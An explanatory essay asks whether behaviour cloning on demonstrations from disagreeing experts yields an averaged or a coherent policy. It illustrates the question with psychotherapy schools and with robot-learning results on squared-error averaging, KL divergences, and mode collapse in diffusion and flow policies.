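# Does training on pooled expert demonstrations produce a coherent method or an incoherent average?

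## What can a model learn from experts who disagree?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of others performing it. Engineers have used it for robot arms, self-driving cars and medical decisions, and more recently for chatbots. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as learning from the behaviour of one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". Treating several people as one expert is harmless when they agree, but skilled people often disagree. It is then not obvious whose behaviour the system will reproduce, or whether it will match any one person's.

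Psychotherapy is a well-documented case of disagreement among experts. Therapists divide into schools, each with a shared theory and set of techniques, and *Integrative Psychotherapy Works* (Zarbo, Tasca and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of varieties of therapy at over 400. Clinical researchers have spent decades recording sessions, rating how closely therapists follow their method, and measuring whether patients get better. Robotics researchers have a different advantage, because they can observe what a learner does with conflicting examples, movement by movement.

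### Demonstrations, policies and behaviour cloning

A person can show a robot arm how to pick up a cup by steering it by remote control while a computer records what the camera sees at each moment and the command the person gives. This recording is called a demonstration. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. For instance, a policy might say "when the cup is here, move the gripper two centimetres to the left". Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations. Engineers use supervised learning to train a neural network to predict the person's command from the camera image, and then let the network steer the arm. The data don't include the person's reasons for each movement. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain, they record only the action the expert took, not the weight she gave to the alternatives.

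The scheme applies to therapy with little change. A session transcript is a demonstration, the conversation so far is the situation, and the therapist's next reply is the action. A developer who trains a language model to predict that reply is cloning behaviour in the same sense as the engineer with the cup.

Two experts may do the same task differently. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that one can grasp by the handle or by the rim. Both grips work, and they are some distance apart. Each such cluster of valid actions is a mode, and data with more than one mode for the same situation are multimodal. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes: experts may have different styles, the options may be equally good, or the experts may have responded to something that the record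 leaves out. The last cause matters a good deal in therapy, because a transcript does not show that one patient was close to tears and another was not. Two replies that seem to follow different doctrines may follow the same doctrine, applied to patients in different states.

### How five schools might answer one remark

Suppose a woman in treatment for depression tells her therapist, "My sister said she'd ring on Sunday and she didn't. People get tired of me." The replies below are made up, but each follows a published description of its school of therapy.

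A cognitive behavioural therapist addresses the thought that makes the event so painful, and might ask, "Shall we write down 'people get tired of me' and look at the evidence for and against it?" *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* (Barth, Munder and colleagues, 2013) describes the aim of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as evaluating, challenging and modifying the patient's dysfunctional beliefs. The therapist actively leads the sessions and sets homework, so this patient might leave with a form for noting the thought whenever it returns.

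A psychodynamic therapist listens for a conflict that recurs across a patient's relationships, and might say, "You said much the same about your mother last month, and I wonder whether you expect me to get tired of you too." The therapist deliberately brings up their own relationship with the patient. The depression guideline from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, includes that relationship as one of the things short-term psychodynamic therapy works on.

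An interpersonal therapist keeps the focus on the sister and asks, "How have things been between the two of you since she moved, and what would you like her to know about Sunday?" According to NICE, interpersonal therapy tries to change relationship patterns and does not directly target the depressive thoughts that go with them. This therapist expects the belief that would be written down in CBT to ease once the relationship with the sister improves.

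A person-centred therapist, in the tradition of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, reflects the patient's feeling back to her from her own point of view, saying, "You waited for that call, and when it didn't come it felt like proof that you wear people out." The therapist offers no theory and sets no task. The school relies on empathy, positive regard for the patient and congruence, its term for the therapist being genuine.

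Emotion-focused therapy builds on the person-centred approach and adds exercises, many of them from Gestalt therapy. A therapist might point to an empty chair and say, "Part of you says that people get tired of you. Could you sit over there, be that part, and say it to her?" The patient then changes seats and answers as the person who was just criticised. *Qualitative Analysis of Chair Tasks in Emotion-Focused Therapy Video Sessions* describes the exercise's purpose as reducing self-criticism and shame and strengthening self-compassion.

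The schools differ in more than emphasis, since one can routinely use a technique that another considers a mistake. *Doing-together with words*, a close analysis of a psychoanalytic session, distinguishes between formulations, which put the client's experience into words from the client's perspective, and interpretations, which present it from the therapist's. The psychodynamic reply above is an interpretation. *What to take up from the patient's talk?* recounts Rogers's view that patients tend to respond to interpretations by resisting further self-exploration, whereas reflections of feeling lead to more of it. A model trained on transcripts from both schools therefore learns from therapists who make interpretations and therapists who avoid them on principle, with nothing in the text to mark which is which.

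The American psychotherapist Everett Shostrom recorded real demonstrations of this kind in 1965, when he filmed one patient, Gloria, with Rogers, with Fritz Perls, a founder of Gestalt therapy, and with Albert Ellis, whose rational emotive therapy is a forerunner of CBT. Gloria was recently divorced and found it hard to be honest with her daughter about dating. Each man took a different approach to the problem, and counselling teachers have shown students the three sessions side by side ever since.

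### Common factors and treatment integrity

Whichever reply she hears, the patient is talking to someone who pays attention, takes her seriously and appears to know what to do next. Ingredients like these, which most psychotherapies share, are called common factors. Zarbo and colleagues' list includes the working relationship between therapist and patient (the "alliance"), the therapist's empathy and positive regard, the patient's expectation of change, and the therapist's ability to inspire hope and offer a more plausible view of the patient and her world. The psychologist Bruce Wampold has turned the idea into a theory called the contextual model. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theory, in which therapy works through an empathic relationship, the hope that a believable explanation creates, and the healthy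 actions that the therapy gets the patient to take. Several different explanations might work, provided they are believable. Researchers have long disputed how much of the benefit comes from common factors, and whether the schools differ in their results at all.

Two other terms, adherence and competence, describe how faithfully and how well a therapist delivers a particular treatment. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, compare adherence to a surgeon's choosing the right operation, and competence to performing it skilfully. A CBT therapist who asks for evidence while the patient is still crying over her sister shows adherence without much competence, which Fairburn and Cooper call "doing the right things badly". A colleague who has agreed to deliver CBT, but who spends the hour on finely judged reflections and never reaches the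 thought, is skilled at something other than CBT, which they call "doing the wrong things well".

Treatment integrity covers adherence, competence and differentiation, which means keeping the treatment distinct from others. Violante, McLeod and Hogue (2025), in *Using a Single Measure To Assess Adherence and Differentiation in Family Therapy*, describe differentiation as avoiding techniques outside the treatment protocol. Without it, researchers comparing two therapies cannot say which one the patients received. Raters judge all three against a manual, so the same warm reflection is central to the therapy under a person-centred manual but a digression under a CBT manual.

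### Four things a learner can do with a pool of experts

Suppose a developer collects transcripts from ten therapists who all heard the remark about the sister. Four practise CBT, three practise psychodynamic therapy and three practise person-centred therapy.

Averaging is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the four CBT therapists answer after two seconds and the other six after twelve. A policy that outputs the mean waits eight seconds, which none of the ten did. For the cup, Gao and colleagues warn that averaging the two grips can produce an invalid grasp. The training objective determines when a learner is pulled towards the mean, but *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that a real network may settle on one of the modes instead. Sentences have no arithmetic midpoint, but a reply can still fall between two positions: "You feel that people get tired of you, though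 that probably isn't true." A person-centred therapist would leave out the correction, and a CBT therapist would ask questions so that the patient could reach that conclusion herself.

A mixture policy divides probability among the experts' actions without blending them, so every reply it gives is one that some therapist gave. It responds to the remark by asking about the thought 40% of the time, bringing up the mother 30% of the time and reflecting the feeling 30% of the time.

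A session takes more than one reply, however, so a policy that has learned a mixture of schools can switch between them partway through. If it picks a school at each turn without regard to its earlier replies, the chance that five replies in a row come from the same school is about 1.5%. In nearly every session it will switch, for example by starting a thought record, dropping it to ask about the patient's mother, and then reflecting the patient's feelings back. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose policies can represent several strategies and still change strategy halfway through a movement. A policy that takes its own earlier replies into account is at least able to stay with one school.

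Following the majority means always giving the most common action. Here that is the CBT question, with four votes against three and three, so the replies of the other six therapists never appear. Language models come close to this behaviour at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates the output on the most likely next words. Majority vote can still switch between schools, because the most common action may come from different therapists at different moments. Suppose the patient looks at the floor and says nothing. The CBT therapists prompt her and the other six wait, so silence now wins by six to four. A policy that chooses the most common action at each moment, regardless of what it did before, will start a thought record and then sit in silence over it, which none of the ten therapists would have done.

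### Endorsed, coherent, effective

We can ask three questions about the behaviour a model learns. Would any expert endorse it? Is it coherent, meaning that its steps serve a single plan or rationale over a whole case? Does it work, in that the cup leaves the table or the patient gets better? Examples show that the answer to one question does not settle the others.

The switching therapist gives only replies that some expert would endorse, but the session as a whole still makes no sense. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis attribute this to behaviour cloning, which often rewards the correct next step without enforcing coherence across the sequence. *SAC-MoE* (2025) reports a similar failure in reinforcement learning, not imitation. A simulated vehicle crossed an area with two sets of driving dynamics, and a controller switched between two policies, one for each set. Although the controller always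 had correct information about which dynamics applied, it got stuck oscillating at the boundaries and scored lower than one of the policies did alone.

A therapist can also satisfy the experts and keep to one plan throughout, yet still fail to help the patient. *Working with the inner critic in patients with depression using chairwork* describes a familiar problem with the cognitive techniques of CBT, where a patient's thinking changes but the emotion does not. The woman with the silent telephone may agree by the fourth session that her sister was just busy, and still feel as unwanted as before.

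People who follow no school of therapy can also help. Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues describe the Vanderbilt I study, which the psychologists Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley ran in the 1970s. College students with interpersonal difficulties saw either highly experienced therapists or college professors twice a week for three to four months. The professors had no training in therapy. Strupp and Hadley chose them for their warmth and told them to talk with the students in whatever ways they thought most helpful. Both groups of students improved more than the control groups did, and the difference between therapists and professors was not significant. Studies of this type are too small to rule out a modest advantage for training, as Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues point out, but the professors' students did improve even though the professors used no school's method.

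The hardest case to judge is a blend of methods chosen for a reason. *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, covers five families of therapy and adds an integrative counsellor who combines, for example, empathetic listening from the humanistic tradition with the cognitive restructuring of CBT. Such a counsellor might first reflect the patient's hurt about Sunday and then turn to the thought, on the theory that people examine a belief more freely once they feel understood. A switching policy could produce the same two replies by chance. The difference shows later in the case, when only the integrative counsellor's choices still follow from that theory. Zarbo and colleagues draw a similar line between integrative therapists, who tie technique to theory and evidence, and eclectic ones, who use whatever may work, regardless of its theoretical basis.

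Plenty of working therapists would accept the blend, though a strict adherent of either school might reject it. In a survey of more than 1,000 psychotherapists that Zarbo and colleagues cite, only 15% used a single theoretical orientation, and the median number was four. Many of the experts in any real pool of transcripts have therefore already combined orientations themselves, so a reply that no textbook contains may still have come from one of them.

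## When does imitation average the experts' actions?

A car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. In the recordings, half the drivers steered left around it and half steered right. In the data, a left turn is −1, straight ahead is 0 and a right turn is +1. A developer trains a network to output one number for this situation, using squared error, the usual loss for numerical predictions. This loss is the squared gap between the network's output and each driver's action, averaged over the drivers.

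If the network outputs +1, it matches half the drivers exactly and misses the others by 2, so its expected loss is ½ × 0² + ½ × 2² = 2. An output of −1 gives the same loss. An output of 0 misses every driver by 1, so its loss is only 1. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the network towards 0, the manoeuvre that every driver avoided.

The result holds for any set of actions. Write y for a driver's action, m for the mean of those actions and a for the network's output. Then:

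E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (m − a)²

The variance measures how much the drivers disagree, and the network can't change it. The other term is zero only when a = m, so the best possible output is the conditional mean, the average of what the drivers did in that situation. More recordings don't help, because they only make the estimate of the mean more precise.

An uneven split moves the mean toward the majority's action but doesn't solve the problem. If 70% of drivers go left (−1) and 30% go right (+1), the output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4. Its expected loss is 0.84, compared with 1.2 for copying the majority. The car drifts left, but it clears the obstacle only if the obstacle is narrow enough. Some averages are harmless, such as the eight-second pause before a therapist's reply.

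The result depends on the loss as well as the data. If the developer minimizes the average gap between the model's output and the experts' actions without squaring it, the best output is the median, which in the 70/30 case is −1, the majority's action. With an even split, every output from −1 to +1 has the same loss, so the objective does not rule out the crash.

### Why text models return a mixture

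Suppose instead that the network has a list of three actions (left, straight and right) and gives each one a probability. The standard loss is now cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the driver's actual choice, averaged over drivers. If drivers choose action i with frequency pᵢ and the network gives it probability qᵢ, the loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

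The entropy H(p) again measures the drivers' disagreement, which the network cannot change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best policy therefore mixes the drivers' actions instead of averaging them, going left 70% of the time, right 30% of the time and never straight ahead. A network that puts 99% on the left turn and 1% on the right has a loss of about 1.39, compared with 0.61 for the mixture, because it gives so little probability to the turn that 30% of drivers made.

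The individual training steps lead to the same result. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores from which the network computes its probabilities as q − p. Training therefore lowers the probability of actions that the network chooses more often than the drivers do, and raises the probability of those it chooses less often, until the network's probabilities match the drivers'.

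Language models learn this way. They choose the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "thought" and "mother". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model has to give some probability to everything in its training text, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of an observed continuation approaches zero. The ideal model for the pool of ten therapists therefore reproduces the 40/30/30 mixture of their replies.

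A text model can still produce a reply that combines two schools. The argument gives the best probabilities only for conversations in the data, and the model has to generalise beyond them for a new patient. It may then join a person-centred opening to a CBT ending, since each is a likely continuation of the words before it. Such a reply comes from generalising rather than averaging, so we can't use the obstacle example to judge how often this happens or whether it does harm. Even a model that has learned the correct mixture at each step may switch schools during a session.

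### Covering every mode or picking one

The KL divergence between the experts' action distribution, p, and the policy's, q, is not symmetric. Cross-entropy training minimises the "forward" direction, KL(p‖q), which weights each error by how often the experts take the action. The "reverse" direction, KL(q‖p), weights each error by how often the policy takes the action. Minimising either one gives q = p if the policy can represent any distribution, but *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* explains that they favour different solutions if it can't.

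Suppose the policy can only output a single bell curve over steering angles. Forward KL heavily penalises it for giving almost no probability to something drivers did, so the best curve covers both groups and is centred at −0.4. Squared error corresponds to fixing the curve's width. Reverse KL penalises the policy for doing what drivers didn't do, but not for leaving a group out. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates that if a policy has to copy one of several separate groups exactly, its penalty is −log of that group's share. Here the penalty is −log 0.7, or 0.36, for going left and −log 0.3, or 1.20, for going right, so the policy copies the majority.

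Behaviour cloning uses forward KL, and several researchers have argued that it shouldn't. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, pointed out that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one mode, and their reverse-KL method did so more reliably than behaviour cloning. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) accepts the loss of variety in order to stay close to the demonstrations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that picking one mode helps most when demonstrations are scarce. However, reverse KL is harder to apply because it depends on how likely the expert would be to take the policy's own actions, which the recordings don't show. Researchers typically estimate this likelihood by training a second network to distinguish the policy's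 behaviour from the expert's.

The rule is weaker for language models. Developers often train a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), forward KL can make a student with limited capacity spread probability too widely, which is the closest equivalent in text to the stretched bell curve. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that reverse KL stops favouring one mode when the teacher's distribution is almost flat, because forward and reverse KL then become equivalent.

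### Policies built to keep modes apart

Robot commands are continuous, so a robot policy has no fixed set of discrete outputs to keep it from averaging the experts' actions. Engineers have tried several ways to prevent this, some that make the commands discrete and others that keep them continuous.

In 1994, Christopher Bishop introduced mixture density networks, which output several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. For the obstacle, a network could place one curve at −1 with weight 0.7 and another at +1 with weight 0.3. The policy picks a curve with probability equal to its weight and draws an action from it. Behavior Transformers, from 2022, sort the recorded actions into clusters before training. The network chooses a cluster, much as a language model chooses a token, and adds a small correction to get a precise action. In both methods, the developer must set the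 number of curves or clusters in advance.

Energy models avoid that choice. The network takes a situation and a candidate action and returns a score, called the energy, which is low for actions like the expert's. In the obstacle example, the energy is low at −1 and +1 and high between them. Training lowers the energy of the recorded action relative to a sample of alternatives, and the robot acts by searching for an action with low energy. Training is unstable because the sample poorly represents the full range of possible actions.

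A latent-variable policy adds a hidden code. During training, an encoder network compresses the situation and the driver's action into a code of a few numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from the situation and the code. The code can record "left" or "right", so the decoder's target is no longer ambiguous. When the car is driving itself, there is no recorded action to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a fixed or learned distribution called the prior. Training therefore includes a penalty that keeps the codes close to the prior.

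To train a diffusion policy, the developer adds random noise to recorded actions and teaches a network to recover the originals. The policy then acts by drawing pure noise and removing it over many small steps. The network's loss is squared error again, so it still learns averages, but over the actions that could have produced a given noisy input. Take the even split between −1 and +1 and a noisy input of 0.3. Under heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 2, the driver could have gone either way, and the network's best guess is about 0.07. The best guess rises to 0.83 when the standard deviation is 0.5, because the driver very likely went right. As the noise falls, small initial differences grow until the action settles on one side. Flow policies work similarly, except that the network learns the velocity that carries a point from noise to action.

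*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach to robot control and compared it with these predecessors. In Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the diffusion policy went around the block on the left or right about equally often and didn't switch sides partway. A mixture-of-Gaussians policy and an energy model both favoured one side, and a Behavior Transformer didn't stick to either. In a simulation with two blocks to push into two targets in any order, the diffusion policy placed both blocks in 94% of trials, compared with 71% for the Behavior Transformer, 1% for the mixture of Gaussians and none for the energy model. Diffusion alone doesn't account for the difference, since a second version of the policy, with a convolutional network in place of a transformer, placed both blocks in only 11% of trials.

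### How regularisation and smoothness erase modes

Datres and colleagues asked what determines whether such policies keep the experts' modes. They built four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes and recorded 1,000 demonstrations of each. A plain regression policy produced an average route on all four tasks and never succeeded. Most of the other policies succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts on the two easier tasks. On the tasks with 16 routes, these policies found nearly every route but completed only a third to a half of their attempts.

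For latent-variable policies, they proved that the decoder can reproduce the demonstrated route only if the code identifies it, which takes log K nats of information when K routes are equally common. If the developer tolerates some errors, the code needs less information, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum. With two routes and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.37 nats instead of 0.69.

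The penalty on the codes works against this. The developer multiplies it by a weight, β, and the penalty is always at least as large as the information the codes carry about the action. A policy that ignores its code pays no penalty and has some fixed loss, C. The best policy's total loss is therefore at most C, so its codes can carry at most C/β of information about the action. If C/β is less than the information needed to tell the routes apart, more training can't keep the routes separate.

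With two routes, C was 0.459, which gives a maximum β of 1.25, but the modes disappeared at much lower values. The policy succeeded in 97% of attempts at β = 0.01, in 17% at 0.31 and in none at 0.62. With four routes, success fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to zero at 0.04. The default β in ACT, a well-known latent-variable policy for robots, is 10. The threshold varies with the task, but Datres and colleagues conclude that this default is likely to produce a policy with a single mode.

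A developer can avoid the limit by requiring only that the codes match the prior as a group. The codes can then separate the routes at any β, but random draws from the prior more often land between the regions the decoder has learned to use. Across the four tasks, the share of valid routes was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with codes drawn from the prior than with codes from the encoder, compared with a gap of 3 points under the ordinary penalty.

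Diffusion and flow policies have no such code. Each uses a neural network to turn a random draw into an action, and the mapping is continuous, so nearby draws lead to nearby actions. The policy's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two draws. If two modes are a distance Δ apart, the draws that lead to one must be at least Δ/L away from the draws that lead to the other. The draws in between lead to actions that belong to neither mode.

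For the obstacle, Δ is 2, so a policy with L = 10 needs a strip of draws 0.2 wide to get from −1 to +1. If the drivers split evenly, the strip lies in the middle of the bell curve and contains about 8% of draws. With L = 2, it contains 38%. Datres and colleagues proved more generally that the number of modes that can each receive more than a chosen share of a policy's probability is at most one plus a constant times L/Δ. They also proved that covering more modes at the same L puts more probability on the invalid actions between them. Their flow policies fit this pattern. On the two easier tasks, the policy stretched draws by 8 and 18 times the distance between modes, and almost none of the actions it produced between modes were invalid. On the tasks with 16 routes, the ratio was 2 to 3, about half of the in-between actions were invalid, and success fell below 50%. Engineers often make networks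 smoother to stabilise training, which lowers L and so makes modes harder to keep apart.

The same researchers tested the policies on a real surgical robot. The robot had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of a sensitive area, and the training data included 45 demonstrations for each side. The regression policy averaged the two and drove into the sensitive area in all 20 trials. A flow policy used both sides equally and succeeded in 19 trials. A latent-variable policy that had collapsed onto one side still succeeded in 17, so a robot can succeed without reproducing the experts' variety if it doesn't average their actions.

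Disagreement this clear may be unusual in the standard tests. Datres and colleagues built a tool that finds similar situations across demonstrations and counts the distinct clusters, or modes, in what the demonstrators did next. It recovered the right number of modes in the navigation tasks. On five common simulation benchmarks, it found an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes, and regression performed about as well as policies designed to handle several. Push-T and block-pushing are among the five, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a policy can keep different modes separate. The averages could still hide a few situations where demonstrators chose different actions, since a demonstrator who has chosen a side has only one sensible way to continue.

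### Balanced data, one direction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, deliberately created such a fork. They started the Push-T block 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They also paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, which made the split exactly even. They then trained ten diffusion policies from different random starting points and ran each one 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in the direction it used more often in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The more frequent direction differed between policies, so neither the data nor the task favoured one side.

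None of this lowered the score, since the policies covered 95% of the target area on average. The collapse does not reflect a majority vote, because there was no majority. However, Chi and colleagues reported an even split on the same task, and the surgical flow policy used both sides equally, so collapse is not inevitable.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the expert data and ran it through the same sampling steps. Its samples went in both directions about equally often, so the problem was in what the network had learned. In the obstacle example, the best guess has to change from near 0 under heavy noise to near ±1 under light noise. The trained networks' guesses barely changed, and at the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, their output varied only 5.6% as much as the ideal denoiser's. Zhang and colleagues argue that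 small chance effects in training then send almost every run to the same side. On this account, the network averages the experts during denoising, and the resulting policy copies only some of them.

Their remedy changes how training pairs actions with noise. Ordinary training pairs them at random, so similar noise may accompany a clockwise action in one example and an anticlockwise action in the next. The new method pairs the actions in each batch with noise samples so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Different regions of noise then correspond to different directions. The share of Push-T runs that went in the preferred direction fell to 65%, with no loss of coverage. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, policies that had used only one arm now used both equally.

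The extra variety sometimes reduced success. The humanoid put fruit on a plate in 60% of trials instead of 75%, and a can in a bin in 90% instead of 100%. Each of these figures comes from a single trained policy and a small number of trials. On a simulated task with four valid solutions, overall success fell from 87% to 73%. The policy from ordinary training never used one of the solutions, and the new policy succeeded in only 40% of its attempts at that solution.

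### One recorded action per situation

Even a perfect training method depends on what the recordings contain. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, note that a robot almost never sees exactly the same scene twice, so each recorded scene comes with only one action and the expert's other options are missing. The data are equally consistent with an expert who chooses freely between left and right and with one who always does the same thing in a given scene but reacts to tiny differences between scenes. Diffusion policies trained on small datasets tend to learn the second behaviour, memorising one action for each scene.

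Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with four equally good types of action. They used datasets of 1,000 examples, with 1, 10 or 100 actions recorded per situation. With one action per situation, the policy used a single type in each situation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no others. With 100 actions per situation, it used all four types evenly. The difference disappeared with 100,000 examples, because the policy then learned the alternatives from similar situations.

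They also tried the idea on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. At randomly chosen moments, they had the demonstrator, a planning program, generate ten separate plans from the same state. In one example, ten samples from the resulting policy included three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from a policy trained on ordinary recordings all used the same grasp. The method needed about 30 times as much computing to collect a dataset of the same size, and it only works if the demonstrator can return to the same state.

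Therapy transcripts have the same gap, because each patient's remark gets only one reply. A model can learn that other therapists would have answered differently only from their replies to similar remarks by other patients. With too few transcripts, it may link the therapist's school to incidental details of wording. Shostrom's films, in which three therapists each interview a patient named Gloria, come closer to recording the alternatives, but she did not present exactly the same situation to each therapist.

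## Does variety among demonstrators harm robots in practice?

The surgical robot drove into the sensitive area because researchers had deliberately trained it on two incompatible routes. In most datasets, several people steer a robot through the same task, each with their own habits, and nobody controls where they differ. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) states the usual expectation that plain behaviour cloning will often average these differences. Tests on ordinary robot tasks support only part of that expectation.

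### Six operators against one

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of dataset in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study that became the robomimic benchmark. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations in simulation. Two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two beginners each recorded a separate set of 50, steering the robot arms with smartphones.

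Policies generally did worse when trained on the six operators' data, even though it included 100 more demonstrations. The table shows success rates for Square, a task in which the robot fits a square nut onto a rod. The recurrent policy uses a network that retains information from recent steps.

| Demonstrations of Square | Plain behaviour cloning | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator, 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
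| Six mixed operators, 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| The two experienced operators, 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The two beginners, 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Experienced operators and beginners, 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the drop to two causes together, "suboptimal and multimodal data". The operators differed in skill as well as style. The proficient operator needed 151 time steps on average to fit the nut, the six operators needed 269, and the beginners among them needed 357. A fumbled grasp is a mistake rather than an alternative strategy, and a policy that learns from it will do worse even without averaging.

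Adding the beginners' data to the experienced operators' data lowered plain behaviour cloning's success rate by 12 percentage points but raised the recurrent policy's by 7. The recurrent policy also outputs a mixture of bell curves instead of a single action. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single action, success rates on the six-operator data fell, including a 58% relative drop on a two-armed task called Transport. The drop looks like an effect of averaging, although a mixture can also accommodate hesitations and slips.

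A cleaner test would pool people who are equally skilled but work differently. Even then, as *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) points out, pooling at a fixed dataset size simultaneously changes how many operators there are, who they are, and how many demonstrations each contributes.

### Regression with the same network

Many engineers have since moved to diffusion and flow policies, which generate actions from noise. A popular explanation for these generative policies' success is that they keep the experts' modes apart. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They suspected that earlier studies had given the best network designs only to the generative policies, so they gave regression policies the same ones. To make a regression policy, they took a flow policy's network, fixed its noise input at zero and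 trained it with squared error to output the action directly.

Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. With a convolutional network, regression scored 0.95 on Push-T and flow 0.98. On LIBERO, a suite of 130 tasks, the researchers adapted a large pre-trained robot model with each method. Flow succeeded in 81.6% of attempts at the longest tasks and regression in 78.0%, but in another category regression succeeded in 97.2% and flow in 95.8%.

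The larger gaps appeared on tasks that demand high precision. In Tool-Hang, the robot assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it. The convolutional network succeeded in 84% of attempts with flow and 68% with regression. The choice of network made at least as much difference, since regression succeeded in 40% to 68% of attempts on this task across three network designs.

With newer networks, regression can also do well on data from mixed operators. On Square, regression with the convolutional network succeeded in 100% of attempts when trained on the proficient operator's data and 94% when trained on the six operators' data. The drop was larger with two transformer networks, at 18 and 22 points. Flow policies can represent several modes instead of averaging them, but they also lost 8 to 18 points on the same data. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the weaker operators' lower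 skill rather than from averaging.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the flow policies had learned separate modes. They placed the Push-T robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left or right is equally good, and drew many actions from the policy. All of them went to one side. They also had the policy execute the average of 64 sampled actions at each step. If the samples had been split between left and right, the average would have sent the robot straight into the block. Averaging lowered the Push-T score from 0.97 to 0.95 and the success rate on Tool-Hang from 0.80 to 0.76.

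This test reveals more about the policy than about the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues found that a diffusion policy can collapse onto one direction even when its data are split exactly evenly, and averaging samples from a collapsed policy does no harm. Regression's high score on Push-T is better evidence about the demonstrations, because regression should have failed if they often contained conflicting actions for the same situation.

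### When the expert never disagrees with itself

To remove disagreement altogether, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrator with a machine. They trained a flow policy on the original data and fixed its noise at zero so that it always gave the same action in the same situation. They then recorded it doing the task from new starting positions and trained new policies on only the successful runs.

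| Training data | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human demonstrations | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic expert | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Flow still performs better when the expert is perfectly consistent, so disagreement can't explain its whole advantage. But the gap narrows by more than half, a change Pan and colleagues call slight. They accept that some hidden disagreement may explain the narrowing.

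Still, it would be wrong to attribute 12 of the 20 points to disagreement, because half of the narrowing comes from flow getting worse. A more consistent expert gives no obvious reason for that decline, which is more likely to have happened because the artificial expert is an imperfect copy of the human one. Only regression's six-point gain fits the averaging account, and part of it may arise because one network's actions are easy for another network to predict.

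A further experiment on Tool-Hang, with smaller networks, supports the same conclusion. Averaged over three network designs, regression's success rate was 0.52 with human data and 0.53 with the deterministic expert's data, while flow's fell from 0.77 to 0.70. The researchers then made the artificial expert pause at random to imitate people's irregular timing. Regression's success rate fell by about one percentage point and flow's by about five. If conflicting timing were holding regression back, regression should have lost more. The human demonstrations of Tool-Hang also came from a single operator, so any disagreement in them is one person's inconsistency, such as waiting for different lengths of time before inserting the hook.

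Pan and colleagues attribute flow's remaining advantage to the way it refines an action over several steps. They built a two-step policy whose first step guesses the action. In training, the second step receives the recorded action with noise added and learns to recover the original; in use, it receives the first guess and improves it. Both steps minimise squared error, and the finished policy has no randomness, so it cannot represent a mixture. Where demonstrators split evenly between two actions, the best output of both steps is the average of the two.

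This policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at Tool-Hang, averaged over the three designs. Versions with only the training noise or only the second step succeeded in 54%. Transport provides stronger evidence, because mixed operators seem to hurt regression badly there. With the convolutional network and the mixed data, regression succeeded in 22% of attempts, flow in 52% and the two-step policy in 62%. The two-step policy has no way to keep strategies apart, yet it did best on data from operators of very different skill, so averaging between strategies is unlikely to be regression's main problem.

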